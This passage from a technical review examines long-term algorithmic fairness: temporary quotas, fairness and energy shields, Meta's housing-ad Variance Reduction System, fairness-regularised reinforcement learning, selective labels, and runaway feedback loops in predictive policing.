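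This depends on the bank being equally good at judging both groups. If it ranks applicants less accurately in one group than in the other, no fairness rule in the model brings the groups together, except by coincidence in a few cases. Other models give different results. According to Williams and Kolter, Mouzannar and colleagues found in *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality* (2018) that groups can still reach equality when the lender misjudges them, and that in some cases they converge without any rule. Williams and Kolter conclude that the effect of such errors depends on the model more than researchers had realised.

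### When people leave

These models keep everyone in the pool of applicants, but *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* lets people stop applying. Each simulated applicant sees the results of ten contacts, eight of them from the applicant's own group. Applicants leave if the bank refuses them twice in a row even though they could repay, or if it refuses them and their own group's refusal rate looks higher than the other group's. Applicants also leave if the bank correctly refuses them.

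The simulation compares no rule, the two usual rules, and a causal rule that requires a person's chance of approval at a later date not to depend on their group. Long-term unfairness measures how far the groups' outcomes have diverged, and 0 is perfectly fair.

| Rule | Still applying in round 5 | Gap between groups in share still applying, round 2 | Same gap, round 5 | Long-term unfairness, round 5 |
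|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 26.6 points | 14.0 points | 0.244 |
| Demographic parity | 18% | 9.4 points | 2.8 points | 0.610 |
| Equal opportunity | 22% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points | 0.329 |
| Causal rule | 24% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | 0.053 |

Having no rule looks fairer than demographic parity or equal opportunity in the last column, partly because so many disadvantaged applicants had left the pool. When the simulation kept everyone in the pool, unfairness without a rule was higher. A bank that watches only its current applicants could mistake the lower unfairness among them for progress and decide it no longer needs a rule. The results are preliminary, since they come from synthetic data and cover only five rounds.

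### A quota that can never end

Economists studied the removal of such rules long before machine learning researchers did. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, ask whether a temporary hiring quota can have permanent benefits. In their model, two groups of workers are equally able. Each worker decides whether to acquire a skill, at a cost that varies from person to person. Employers want skilled workers for a better job but see only an imperfect test result. If they believe that few members of a group have the skill, they demand better evidence from that group. Skilled members are then less likely to get the better job, so fewer members acquire the skill, which confirms the employers' belief.

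A quota that requires equal rates of promotion to the better job may break this circle. Coate and Loury prove that it does if a stricter standard always reduces the share of a group that gets the job, even after counting its effect on how many workers acquire the skill. In any equilibrium under the quota, employers then hold the same beliefs about both groups, and removing the quota changes nothing. As a rough guide, this condition holds when the test reveals little, or when the skill is a poor investment for the average worker even with the strongest incentives.

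When the condition fails, the quota can become permanent. This example uses invented numbers in a simple version of their model. A test can return pass, unclear or fail. Skilled workers pass 40% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Unskilled workers get an unclear result 20% of the time and otherwise fail. An employer gains 1 from a skilled worker in the better job and loses 3 from an unskilled one, so it gives that job to workers with unclear results only if at least half of their group has the skill. The better job is worth 0.75 to a worker, and workers' costs of acquiring the skill are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

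| | Majority | Minority, no quota | Minority, with quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job with the skill | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Chance of the job without the skill | 20% | 0% | 47% |
| Share who acquire the skill | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Share who get the job | 68% | 12% | 68% |

If the minority is below about 8% of the workforce, employers can meet the quota most cheaply by promoting a third of the minority workers who fail the test. The skill then raises a minority worker's chance of the job by 53 percentage points, compared with 80 for the majority, so fewer minority workers acquire it. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. The quota also allows an equal outcome, with 60% of each group skilled, but this outcome is unstable, and employers who start with low expectations never reach it.

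The quota has raised the skilled share of the minority from 30% to 40%, but this is still below the 50% at which employers would voluntarily give the benefit of the doubt. If the quota ends, employers will go back to demanding a pass, and the share will return to 30%. With other numbers, the quota can lower the skilled share. Coate and Loury suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable, because it strengthens the incentive that the quota weakens.

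### A rule at the point of entry

Hu and Chen (2017) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* by applying the rule at a different point. Workers first enter a temporary labour market, where firms must hire workers from each group at equal rates. They then move to a permanent market, where firms may hire whichever workers have performed best. One worker's good record improves the whole group's reputation, which encourages others in the group to invest in their skills. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, parity in the temporary market provably leads to a fair long-term equilibrium in the permanent one.

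Hu and Chen write that the rule "need not be permanent". An earlier version of their paper, *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (2017), adds that without a targeted intervention the unequal equilibrium may never shift, even though it is also inefficient.

Hu and Chen's rule probably leads to a different result from Coate and Loury's quota because it gives people only a chance to build a record. They still have to perform well to get a permanent job, whereas under Coate and Loury's quota a minority worker may get the better job without the skill. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, Hu and Chen's rule keeps the leg-up effect and avoids most of the loss of motivation.

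### Employers after the duty ended

Real-world evidence on what happens after a fairness rule is removed comes from human employers, not algorithms. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied American firms between 1978 and 2004. Firms with sizeable federal contracts had to make good-faith efforts to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Firms regularly gained and lost these contracts, so Miller could follow about 36,000 workplaces before, during and after the period when this duty applied.

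In the five years after a workplace first came under the duty, the Black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, from a base of about 14%. In the five years after the duty ended, the share rose by another 0.8 points. Growth slowed in the main estimates, to roughly half its rate just before the duty ended, but the share did not fall.

Miller found little sign that firms kept their gains in Black employment because they hoped to win another contract. The Black share of a firm's workforce did not predict whether it would get its first contract, and the gains were just as persistent in firms that never got another.

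Coate and Loury's mechanism is unlikely to explain the result, because a duty on one employer hardly changes workers' incentives across the labour market. Miller argues that the duty led firms to invest in better ways of assessing applicants, such as trained recruiters, job tests and links with schools. Once a firm has paid for these, it has reason to keep using them. The evidence is only suggestive, and Miller can't rule out other explanations, such as employers changing their beliefs.

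Miller reports that Kurtulus (2016), using some of the same data, found a much smaller effect that disappeared within about four years. Miller argues that earlier studies understated the effect because they compared current contractors with all other firms, including former contractors that were still hiring differently.

In *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, Amalia Miller and Segal (2012) also found lasting gains when they studied affirmative action that followed discrimination lawsuits at American police forces and other law enforcement agencies. It raised Black employment by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends, and the gains did not erode in the fifteen years after it ended.

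An algorithm does not necessarily behave like these firms. If a bank removes a fairness constraint from the outputs of an otherwise unchanged scoring system, the old cut-offs return with the next decision. The closest equivalent to Miller's explanation would be a bank that used the period under the rule to get better at judging applicants from the group. The same distinction applies to shields, where a policy behaved well after the shield was removed only if training had changed the policy.

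### When the lender has reason to continue

A fairness rule is easier to lift if the decision-maker would by then make the same decisions without it. Two 2026 studies describe how this could happen in lending.

In Jabbari and Wang's model, fairness costs the bank little in the long run, but this depends on scores having a maximum. If the bank simply keeps lending to people who have repaid so far, nearly everyone whose score tends to rise with a loan eventually reaches that maximum, whatever their group. At that point the fairness rule could end with little effect on the bank's choices.

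However, the policy never lends to people whose loans would, on average, both lose money and lower their scores. In the previous section's lending example, these people make up 70% of the disadvantaged group and 10% of the other, so most of the disadvantaged group would gain nothing. The gap closes among the remaining borrowers partly because scores have a maximum, and it might not close for an outcome without one, such as wealth.

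Valdrighi and colleagues found that the bank gains from borrowers who repay and come back. In their main test, the bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even on someone with an 83% chance of repaying. If repayment raised this person's chance to 90%, the next loan would earn 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. The first loan has an 83% chance of leading to the second, so it is worth about 0.33 to the bank in the following round, although it earns nothing on average now. If the borrower defaults, the bank can refuse the next application and lose nothing more.

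A bank that has seen these returns may keep the lower cut-off after the rule ends, but one that maximises each round's profit will raise it again. Valdrighi and colleagues update the population only once, so their study doesn't show how long the advantage lasts.

### What decides whether a rule can be temporary

Whether a fairness rule's effects survive its removal depends mostly on whether the gap comes from where the groups started or from something that still acts on them. Low expectations, a poor credit history and an employer's lack of experience with a group are starting points, and a rule that runs for long enough may remove them for good. Differences in how groups respond to decisions, scores biased against one group, and less accurate predictions for one group continue after the rule ends and recreate the gap, so they need direct treatment. For example, Zhang and colleagues show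 that support which makes people more likely to become or stay qualified always raises a group's equilibrium qualification rate, whether it goes to accepted or refused applicants.

A gap in starting points isn't enough for a temporary rule to work. The rule must also last until the group passes the tipping point, without weakening people's reasons to qualify along the way. Evaluators can't tell from selection rates whether either condition holds, because the rule keeps those rates equal. In the quota example, 68% of each group gets the better job, but the gains would disappear if the quota ended, which is evident only from the skill rates of 60% and 40%.

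## Is long-run fairness better enforced at run time or learned in training?

Enforcement at run time is more reliable for meeting a numerical target by a set date. Training is better at moving a population towards a state where the target is easy to meet, if the model of how people respond is roughly right. The evidence comes mostly from simulations. The main exception is an advertising system that Meta runs under a legal settlement.

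### Shields that count decisions

A classifier that treats two groups identically on average can still favor one group in a given batch of decisions. Suppose a bank gives every applicant a 50% chance of approval, whatever their group. Among the first ten applicants from each group, the approval rates will differ by at least 20 percentage points about half the time. This matters if a regulator checks the figures every quarter.

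*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an output-layer constraint. The shield receives each applicant's group, the classifier's recommendation and a cost for changing that recommendation, and then makes the final decision. After $T$ decisions, the gap between the groups must be at most $\kappa$, regardless of the order in which people applied. The shield meets this requirement at the lowest expected cost.

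Dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the deadline, finds the right decision for every situation. Let $v(\tau)$ be the lowest expected cost of finishing on target after the history $\tau$. At the deadline, $v$ is zero if the gap is at most $\kappa$ and infinite if it is larger. Before the deadline,

$$v(\tau) = \sum_{x} \theta(x)\,\min\big\{\,v(\tau,\text{keep}),\;\; c + v(\tau,\text{change})\,\big\}$$

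Here $x$ stands for the next applicant's group, recommendation and cost of change $c$, and $\theta(x)$ is the probability of that combination.

Suppose a company will decide on ten people from each group, and the groups' acceptance rates may differ by at most 20 percentage points. It has accepted 6 of 10 from group A and 3 of the first 8 from group B, so it must accept at least one of the last two from B. The classifier accepts people from B 30% of the time, and each change to its decisions carries a penalty of 1. If the classifier rejects the ninth person, keeping that decision carries an average penalty of only 0.7, because the classifier may accept the tenth person anyway. The shield therefore keeps the rejection and accepts the tenth person regardless of the classifier's decision. If the ninth person were a borderline case with a penalty of only 0.5 for accepting them, the shield would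 accept them instead.

A drawback is that the shield makes the group totals fair partly by treating similar individuals differently. In the example, the tenth person is certain of a place, but an equally qualified person earlier in the queue might have had a 30% chance.

For demographic parity, the calculation needs only four running counts: how many people from each group have applied, and how many of them the company has accepted. This keeps it fast, and computing a shield for 100 decisions took about a second.

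Cano and colleagues tested shields on four standard datasets about income, criminal defendants, credit and bank marketing. The classifiers never exceeded the permitted gap at the deadline when they had a shield, but without one they exceeded it in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity.

With a permitted gap of 10 points, demographic parity shields lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points on most datasets and by up to 9 on the bank marketing data, but equal opportunity shields lowered it by more than 50 points on the German Credit data. That loss was probably so large because the guarantee has to hold even for very unlucky sequences of applicants. If only one qualified member of a group has applied, that group's acceptance rate is either 0% or 100%, so the gap can be small only if the shield has treated nearly all qualified applicants in the other group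 the same way.

A shield built for one deadline also guarantees nothing about the next. Decisions that are fair within each period can still be unfair overall, as with the bank that equalised its rates in each of two years. Cano and colleagues tried two remedies over ten periods of 50 decisions. Reusing the same shield in every period met the cumulative demographic parity target in 96% of runs, while recomputing it at the start of each period, using all past decisions, met the target in all runs.

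### What the counts leave out

The guarantee for a single deadline holds even if the shield's estimates about future applicants are wrong, because those estimates affect only the cost. So approval rates would still match if the population changed. But the formula assumes the mix of applicants stays the same whatever the shield decides, and Cano and colleagues leave the effect of decisions on people to future work.

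The omission can be serious. In the earlier lending example, group A makes up 20% of applicants, and the bank approves 10% of A and 60% of B. A shield with a 10-point tolerance would raise A's approval rate to 50%, because that takes 8 changes per 100 applicants, whereas lowering B's rate would take 32. If the shield weights all changes equally, as in the experiments above, it treats a refused applicant with a 70% chance of repaying the same as one with a 50% chance, so its extra loans would go to both kinds in proportion to their numbers. Each extra loan would lower the borrower's score by 27.5 points on average, and A's average score would fall by 5.75 points.

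If the penalty for changing a decision depended on the applicant's chance of repaying, the shield could favour applicants who were more likely to repay, and A's average would fall by as little as 0.75 points. Approval rates would be the same under both shields.

### Energy shields

The shields described so far tend to do nothing until a limit is near and then take full control. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a gentler kind that changes decisions at random, with a probability that grows as the record becomes more unfair.

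Their simplest example is a website that shows an advertisement from one of two companies to each visitor. Suppose the companies have paid for equal shares, but the site's policy picks company A 65% of the time. Let $p$ be this probability and $\mu$ the share of past advertisements that came from A. The shield uses an energy function $\zeta(\mu)$, which is zero at a chosen pivot $\kappa$ and rises on either side. If A's share is above the pivot, the shield replaces an advertisement from A with probability $\zeta(\mu)$. If it is at or below the pivot, the shield does the same to B. The chance that the next advertisement comes from A is then

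$$f(\mu) = \begin{cases} p + (1-p)\,\zeta(\mu) & \text{if } \mu \leq \kappa \\ p\,\big(1-\zeta(\mu)\big) & \text{if } \mu > \kappa \end{cases}$$

The share settles where $f(\mu) = \mu$. For it to settle at 50%, $\zeta(0.5)$ must be $0.15/0.65$, or about 23%. The shield then changes 15% of all decisions in the long run, the minimum needed to move the share from 65% to 50%. The pivot must be below 50%, because the shield has no effect at the pivot.

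The paper proves that the share converges to the target with probability one, and gives a similar result for the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. These results do not establish how long convergence takes. A separate bound limits the chance of being outside a tolerated range at a given time, but it is loose. For a target of 50% and a tolerance of 10 points, the bound falls below 5% only after about 12,000 decisions. The design procedure therefore computes the risk exactly for earlier decisions and uses the bound only for later ones.

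The main experiment compared energy shields with the two periodic fairness shields described above, on 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and training method. These are the averages over 500 decisions:

| | Energy shield | Same shield reused each period | Shield recomputed each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after a third of the run | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| Gap at the end | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.072 |
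| Decisions changed | 24.7 | 23.5 | 5.9 |

The energy shields finished with the smallest gap, but the comparison favours them. The older shields only had to keep the gap below 0.15, while the energy shields also had a long-run target of below 0.075. The recomputed shield met its looser target with a quarter as many changes as the energy shields. An organisation that only has to satisfy a legal limit might well prefer the recomputed shield.

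Energy shields can cope with some change in the population. If the policy's decision rate drifts unpredictably, a strong enough shield still keeps the long-run average within an interval, but can no longer guarantee a single target. This holds whatever causes the drift, including people's reactions to earlier decisions. However, the guarantee covers only the rate of decisions, and the method doesn't measure whether those decisions help anyone.

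### Meta's housing advertisements

Platforms such as Facebook can show a housing advertisement mostly to one group even if the advertiser targets everyone. The platform auctions each chance to show an advertisement, and its predictions of who will click affect who sees which advertisement. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discriminatory advertising and agreed to build a correction called the Variance Reduction System.

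Roy Austin Jr, Meta's vice president of civil rights, announced in January 2023 that the system was running for US housing ads and would extend to employment and credit. According to the part of the statement reproduced in TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts*, the system is meant to help "advance the equitable distribution of ads".

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system works, drawing on Meta's technical papers and the settlement documents. For each group, Meta compares its share of the times people see the advertisement with its share of all advertisements recently shown to the targeted audience. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

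$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \big|\,\text{eligible share}_g - \text{delivered share}_g\,\big|$$

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but 40% of an advertisement's delivery goes to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. Among housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, the settlement requires a variance of at most 10% by estimated race for 81% of advertisements, and by gender for 91.7%.

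When delivery drifts from this baseline, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid in individual auctions. It doesn't change the click predictions, so the correction happens at run time, although a trained model chooses whether to raise or lower each bid. That model doesn't receive the viewer's race or gender directly.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying 36 pairs of advertisements, half for measuring race and half for gender. Both copies in a pair advertised the same product, such as a hair treatment, golf, a university course or insurance, but they labelled one as a housing advertisement to switch the system on. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

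| | System off | System on |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a race variance above 10% | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Average number of people reached | – | 9.8% lower |
| Average cost of reaching 1,000 people | – | 12.0% higher |

The system brought the race variance below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs. The gender variance had less room to improve because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs with the system off.

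Advertisers paid the extra cost, and fewer people saw an opportunity for the same budget. For the hair product, both groups lost reach in four of six comparisons. This is levelling down, in which a gap closes because the better-off group loses and the other gains nothing.

The size of these effects is somewhat uncertain. Meta doesn't publish the eligible shares, so Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements with the system on. This makes those advertisements look somewhat closer to the baseline. The two copies in each pair also went to different people so that the copies wouldn't compete with each other.

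Meta's voluntary extension looked weaker. The hair product advertisement went to Black users 60–65% of the time with no label, 55–60% when labelled as employment or credit, and 43–44% when labelled as housing.

The settlement's measure has gaps. It counts views rather than people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero by gender. The target also gives small and large campaigns equal weight. In a sample of political advertisements, exempting the largest 19% would leave out 79% of all views. Imana and colleagues show that the terms would allow Meta to exempt large campaigns, but not that it does so.

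They also tried a simpler correction, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same total budget. Advertisers often don't know their audience's demographics, but Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates it already makes. The lost reach therefore seems to come from how Meta enforces the rule at run time, not from enforcement itself.

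### Putting fairness into the advantage

Training can take account of what a decision leads to. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, change the advantage $\hat{A}$, the estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average. If $\Delta_t$ is the unfairness at step $t$ and $\omega$ the level they tolerate, the new advantage is

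$$\hat{A}_\beta = \beta_0\,\hat{A} \;-\; \beta_1 \max(0,\ \Delta_t - \omega) \;-\; \beta_2\, I_t \max(0,\ \Delta_{t+1} - \Delta_t)$$

The factor $I_t$ is 1 when unfairness is above the tolerated level and 0 otherwise. The second term penalizes being above that level, and the third penalizes letting unfairness grow further. The weights $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much each term counts.

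Suppose a loan has an ordinary advantage of 0.08, the approval gap is 0.15, the tolerated gap is 0.05, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If the loan widens the gap to 0.20, its new advantage is 0.08 − 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.005. If it narrows the gap, the 0.025 penalty for widening it no longer applies, and the new advantage is 0.03.

The second term is the same for every action in a given state, so on average it doesn't favour any of them. The third term does favour some actions, but it covers only the next step, whereas a penalty in the reward would add up over all later steps. The method can therefore optimise long-run profit while measuring fairness mainly by the change at the next step.

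Yu and colleagues tested it in three simulations. In the first, an agent divides 6 units of attention among 5 or 10 sites to discover incidents, which become more common at sites it ignores. The second is the lending simulation described by Srinivasan, with seven possible credit scores. In the third, an agent gives out one vaccine per step, for 20 steps, in a small social network with two communities. They measured fairness by the gaps in the share of incidents discovered, the approval rate among reliable borrowers, and vaccinations relative to new infections, respectively.

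They compared the method with simple rules, with a fairness penalty in the reward, and with constrained policy optimization, which keeps the expected cost under a budget:

| Simulation | Simple greedy rule | Penalty in the reward | Constrained policy optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sites | Lower reward, but fairest by the end | About equal | Lower reward |
| 10 sites | Performance collapsed | Lower reward and less fair | Equally fair, with higher reward early on |
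| Lending | Lower profit | Slightly worse | Among the fairest, but failed to make a profit |
| Vaccination | Lower reward and less fair | Equally fair, slightly higher reward | Among the fairest, but lowest reward |

*Each entry describes the alternative relative to advantage regularisation.*

These rankings come from averages over 10 trials for the first two simulations and 200 for vaccination. The new method clearly beat a reward penalty only when there were 10 sites. In that simulation, it also trained two to three times as fast as constrained policy optimization, which is probably its most practical advantage.

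The results with 5 sites also show how an objective can distort behaviour. Constrained policy optimization drove incidents to zero early on and scored badly because the reward comes from discovering incidents, and there were none left to discover. The higher-scoring policies kept incidents at a manageable level, although people living near those sites would presumably prefer none.

Yu and colleagues' method has weights that need tuning, although they present it as a way to avoid designing rewards by hand. They used different weights in each simulation. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) later trained a lending policy with the same method, but set both fairness weights to 0.25 instead of 0.5. People therefore still have to choose the trade-off between profit and fairness, and that choice is harder to read from weights than from a stated limit.

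### Fair decisions and equal circumstances

A policy can keep approval rates fair across groups while the groups' credit scores drift apart. In *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024) set separate requirements for short-term fairness, which concerns the decisions over a recent window, and long-term fairness, which concerns the gap between the groups' circumstances.

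They measure the long-term gap by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in one group's scores that would make the two groups' distributions identical. If half of one group had to move up by one point, the distance would be 0.5. A small distance makes many fairness rules easier to satisfy. Suppose a policy ignores group membership, and its chance of approving someone changes by at most 20 percentage points for each point of score. With a distance of 0.5, the two groups' approval rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Closing the gap in scores could therefore remove much of the need for a rule on approvals.

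For short-term fairness, Hu and colleagues use a correction they call action massaging. When the policy chooses an action and a fairer one has a similar probability, the method carries out the fairer action and trains the policy as if it had chosen that action. The permitted difference in probability starts at zero and, in the lending simulation, is close to 1 by the end of training, so the method can eventually overturn almost any decision.

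Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft policies learned nothing useful when the training data recorded a shield's replacement actions as the policy's own. Hu and colleagues trained in much the same way, also with the PPO learning algorithm, but phased the replacements in, starting with decisions where the policy was nearly indifferent. This may be why their training still worked.

For long-term fairness, they add a term to the advantage, as Yu and colleagues do. If $D_t$ is the gap in circumstances and $\delta$ the tolerated short-term unfairness, the term is proportional to

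$$\begin{cases} \min(0,\ D_t - D_{t+1}) & \text{if short-term unfairness is above } \delta \\ \max(0,\ D_t - D_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An action gets a bonus to its advantage if it narrows the long-term gap while the short-term rule holds, and a penalty if it widens that gap while the rule is broken. When the two aims conflict, the advantage does not change.

In the lending simulation, Yu and colleagues' method, the new method, and a lender that applied equal opportunity in every round all kept the short-term gap below 0.1 and earned similar profits. The long-term gap widened over time under Yu and colleagues' method, but under the new method it was the smallest of all and kept shrinking.

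The new method also had the smallest long-term gap in the incident and vaccination simulations, while Yu and colleagues' method had the best short-term fairness but did poorly on reward. Each method tends to do well on the kind of fairness it was built for, and these results are less favourable to Yu and colleagues' method than their own tests, partly because the measures differ. In the incident simulation, for example, Hu and colleagues define short-term fairness as giving every site equal attention.

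When Hu and colleagues removed action massaging and kept only the long-term fairness term, short-term fairness was no longer assured during training, so pursuing equal circumstances in the long run does not guarantee equal treatment in the meantime.

### Learning without a model of people

These policies learned in simulators whose designers wrote the rules. A real lender doesn't know how its decisions will change borrowers, and may have to learn that from actual applicants. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. The goal is to maximize total reward over a fixed number of steps while keeping total unfairness within a limit.

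Without knowing how people respond, no one can guarantee that a policy will stay within such a limit from the start. Yin and colleagues therefore bound the total reward lost compared with the best policy and the total unfairness above the limit, both over $K$ episodes of learning. With high probability, both totals grow no faster than $\sqrt{K}$. The average excess unfairness per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving the bound on it takes four times as many episodes.

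The bound on unfairness is also a weaker guarantee for the people involved than it sounds, because it adds up shortfalls and surpluses across episodes. Unusually fair treatment later can cancel unfair treatment earlier, even if different people are affected. The proof requires rewards and transitions to be linear in a known set of features. Real populations may not meet this condition, and Yin and colleagues use a neural network to find features that roughly meet it.

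They also try a standard deep reinforcement learning method without such a guarantee. In their simulations, the learned policies earned less immediate reward but moved the population to a better equilibrium. These policies also avoided a trap in which a lender keeps satisfying a short-term rule while the underlying gap widens, so the rule requires ever larger corrections.

### When refused applicants' outcomes stay hidden

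Most of this work also assumes that the bank learns whether every applicant would have repaid, but in practice it finds out only for the loans it makes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that a policy can look fair among accepted people and be unfair overall. The extreme case is equal opportunity, which compares the groups' approval rates among applicants who would repay. If a bank counts only accepted applicants, that rate is 100% in both groups by definition, so the measured gap is always zero.

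The bank can instead predict whether refused applicants would have repaid, but errors in those predictions distort the gap. Suppose it wants the share of people able to repay to become equal in groups 1 and 0. If $r$ is a group's refusal rate and $\varepsilon$ the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among its refused members, then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_1\varepsilon_1 - r_0\varepsilon_0)$$

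Suppose group 1's true average chance of repaying is 6 percentage points higher than group 0's. The bank refuses 60% of group 0, and its model overestimates the refused applicants' chance of repaying by 10 points but makes no error for group 1. The measured gap is then 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0. Training on this measure could reward a policy for shifting refusals towards people whose chance of repaying the model overestimates.

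To prevent this, the paper's algorithm keeps the measured gap and an upper estimate of the distortion each below half of the permitted gap. It estimates errors among refused people from accepted people who resemble them. This works only if the bank sometimes accepts such people, so the algorithm encourages some exploratory lending. In simulations based partly on real data, it did about as well as an agent that could see everyone's true outcome.

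Fairness shields have the same problem when they enforce equal opportunity, because they must learn after each decision whether the person was qualified. The benchmark datasets include this information for everyone, but a lender's records would not. Shields that enforce demographic parity don't need this information.

### Guarantees or foresight

The closest thing to a direct comparison involves a lender that applies equal opportunity in each round, setting its cut-offs afresh from current information rather than learning a long-run policy. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, this lender was the fairest on that criterion, while their trained policy earned more and came fairly close on fairness. The rule-based lender had an advantage because it knew the exact distribution of scores and everyone's chance of repaying. In Hu and colleagues' version, training with both kinds of fairness left a smaller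 gap in credit scores than the rule did, at a similar profit, which is a benefit that a method based on counting decisions can't be expected to provide.

Learning foresight takes far more experience than building a fairness shield. A shield takes about a second to compute, whereas *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* trained its agents for 2 million steps on lending and 20 million on the original incident simulation. A bank couldn't run 2 million experiments on its customers, so it would have to train the policy in a simulator. The policy would then depend on the simulator's assumptions about how borrowers react to a loan or a refusal, while a shield that guarantees approval rates would not. Small changes in such assumptions can reverse the effect of a fairness rule.

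If a law sets a rate and a date, a shield is therefore the safer choice, with a penalty for changing each decision that reflects how the decision would affect the person. If the aim is to close a gap in circumstances, the policy has to learn from those circumstances, or the lender has to target them directly, as Liu and colleagues propose. Shields and fairness training also work together. In the experiments on fairness shields, the typical loss of accuracy was smaller for classifiers already trained for fairness, because the shield had fewer decisions to change.

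## What happens when a system is retrained on the results of its own decisions?

Most of the lenders described so far either keep a fixed scoring model or learn in a simulator. When an operator instead retrains a system on records of its own decisions, a small error can become large. Retraining can also make a correction permanent, because the corrected decisions become training data too.

### Patrols that follow their own records

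Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the simplest case, with one officer and two areas. Each day the software sends the officer to one area, chosen at random with probability equal to that area's share of all recorded incidents. If the officer finds a crime there, it goes into the records. Nothing is recorded for the other area that day.

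This process works like drawing balls from an urn. Balls of two colours stand for records from areas A and B. One draws a ball, puts it back, patrols that area, and adds another ball of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. If the urn holds $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls, and a visit turns up a crime with probability $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$, the chance that the next new ball comes from B is

$$\frac{n_B\lambda_B}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

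Suppose the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, so B has 52.4% of the crime.

| B's share of records, and so of patrols | Chance that the next record comes from B | The same chance after the repair described below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% | 52.4% |
| 75% | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 52.4% |

Without the repair, B's share of new records is always higher than its share of old ones, so its overall share tends to keep climbing. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go to B, but this can take a very long time. If each area starts with 50 records and we ignore chance fluctuations, B's share would reach two thirds only after about 150,000 records. It rises much faster if the crime rates differ more or the software discards old records.

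In a more realistic simulation, Ensign and colleagues used the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents, 609 and 379. Estimates of drug use put the first area's true share of incidents at 56.7%. Each record had a 1% chance of disappearing per day, to imitate software that relies on recent data. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model converged on sending every patrol to the first area.

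Reports from residents reduce the problem because they don't depend on where the police go. If the software gives equal weight to residents' reports and patrol findings, the paper's formula gives the first area a share of about 60%, close to the correct figure. But this result assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, and there is considerable evidence that they don't.

### Correcting the data or the patrols

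The repair is to discard some of the patrols' findings before they reach the software. If 90% of patrols go to B, this means dropping 90% of the records from B and 10% of those from A. The chance of adding a record from B is then proportional to $n_B\lambda_B \times n_A$, and for A it is $n_A\lambda_A \times n_B$. The counts cancel, which leaves the true ratio of crime rates. Keeping every record but giving less weight to those from areas that police visit more often would waste less data.

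This filter changes neither the software nor its outputs. Ensign and colleagues tested it in 300 simulated year-long runs of PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities used at the time. Without the filter, PredPol's predictions fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the right ratio. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around that ratio.

A patrol quota would be an output-layer constraint on the same system. Ensign and colleagues did not test one, but its effects follow from their model. Suppose A and B have crime rates of 10% and 11%, and the city reserves 30% of patrols for A. This prevents the worst outcome, and records from A keep coming in. But B still gets 70% of patrols and therefore 72% of new records, so without the quota the software would send B more patrols than the quota allows. The drift resumes as soon as the quota ends. A quota that split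 patrols evenly would produce records in proportion to the crime rates, but once it ended, patrols would follow the records and B's share would start to climb again.

A quota would work best together with the repair, because the quota guarantees some data from A and the repair turns that data into a correct estimate. Neither would help if officers recorded the same behaviour more often in one area than in the other.

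### When retraining settles down

The urn is a special case of a wider problem. If a bank predicts that someone is likely to default and charges a high interest rate as a result, the rate itself makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative if they influence the outcome they are about. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use, and $\ell$ the loss, a measure of error. Each round of retraining finds the best model for the data that the previous one produced:

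$$\theta_{t+1} = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is stable if retraining returns the same model.

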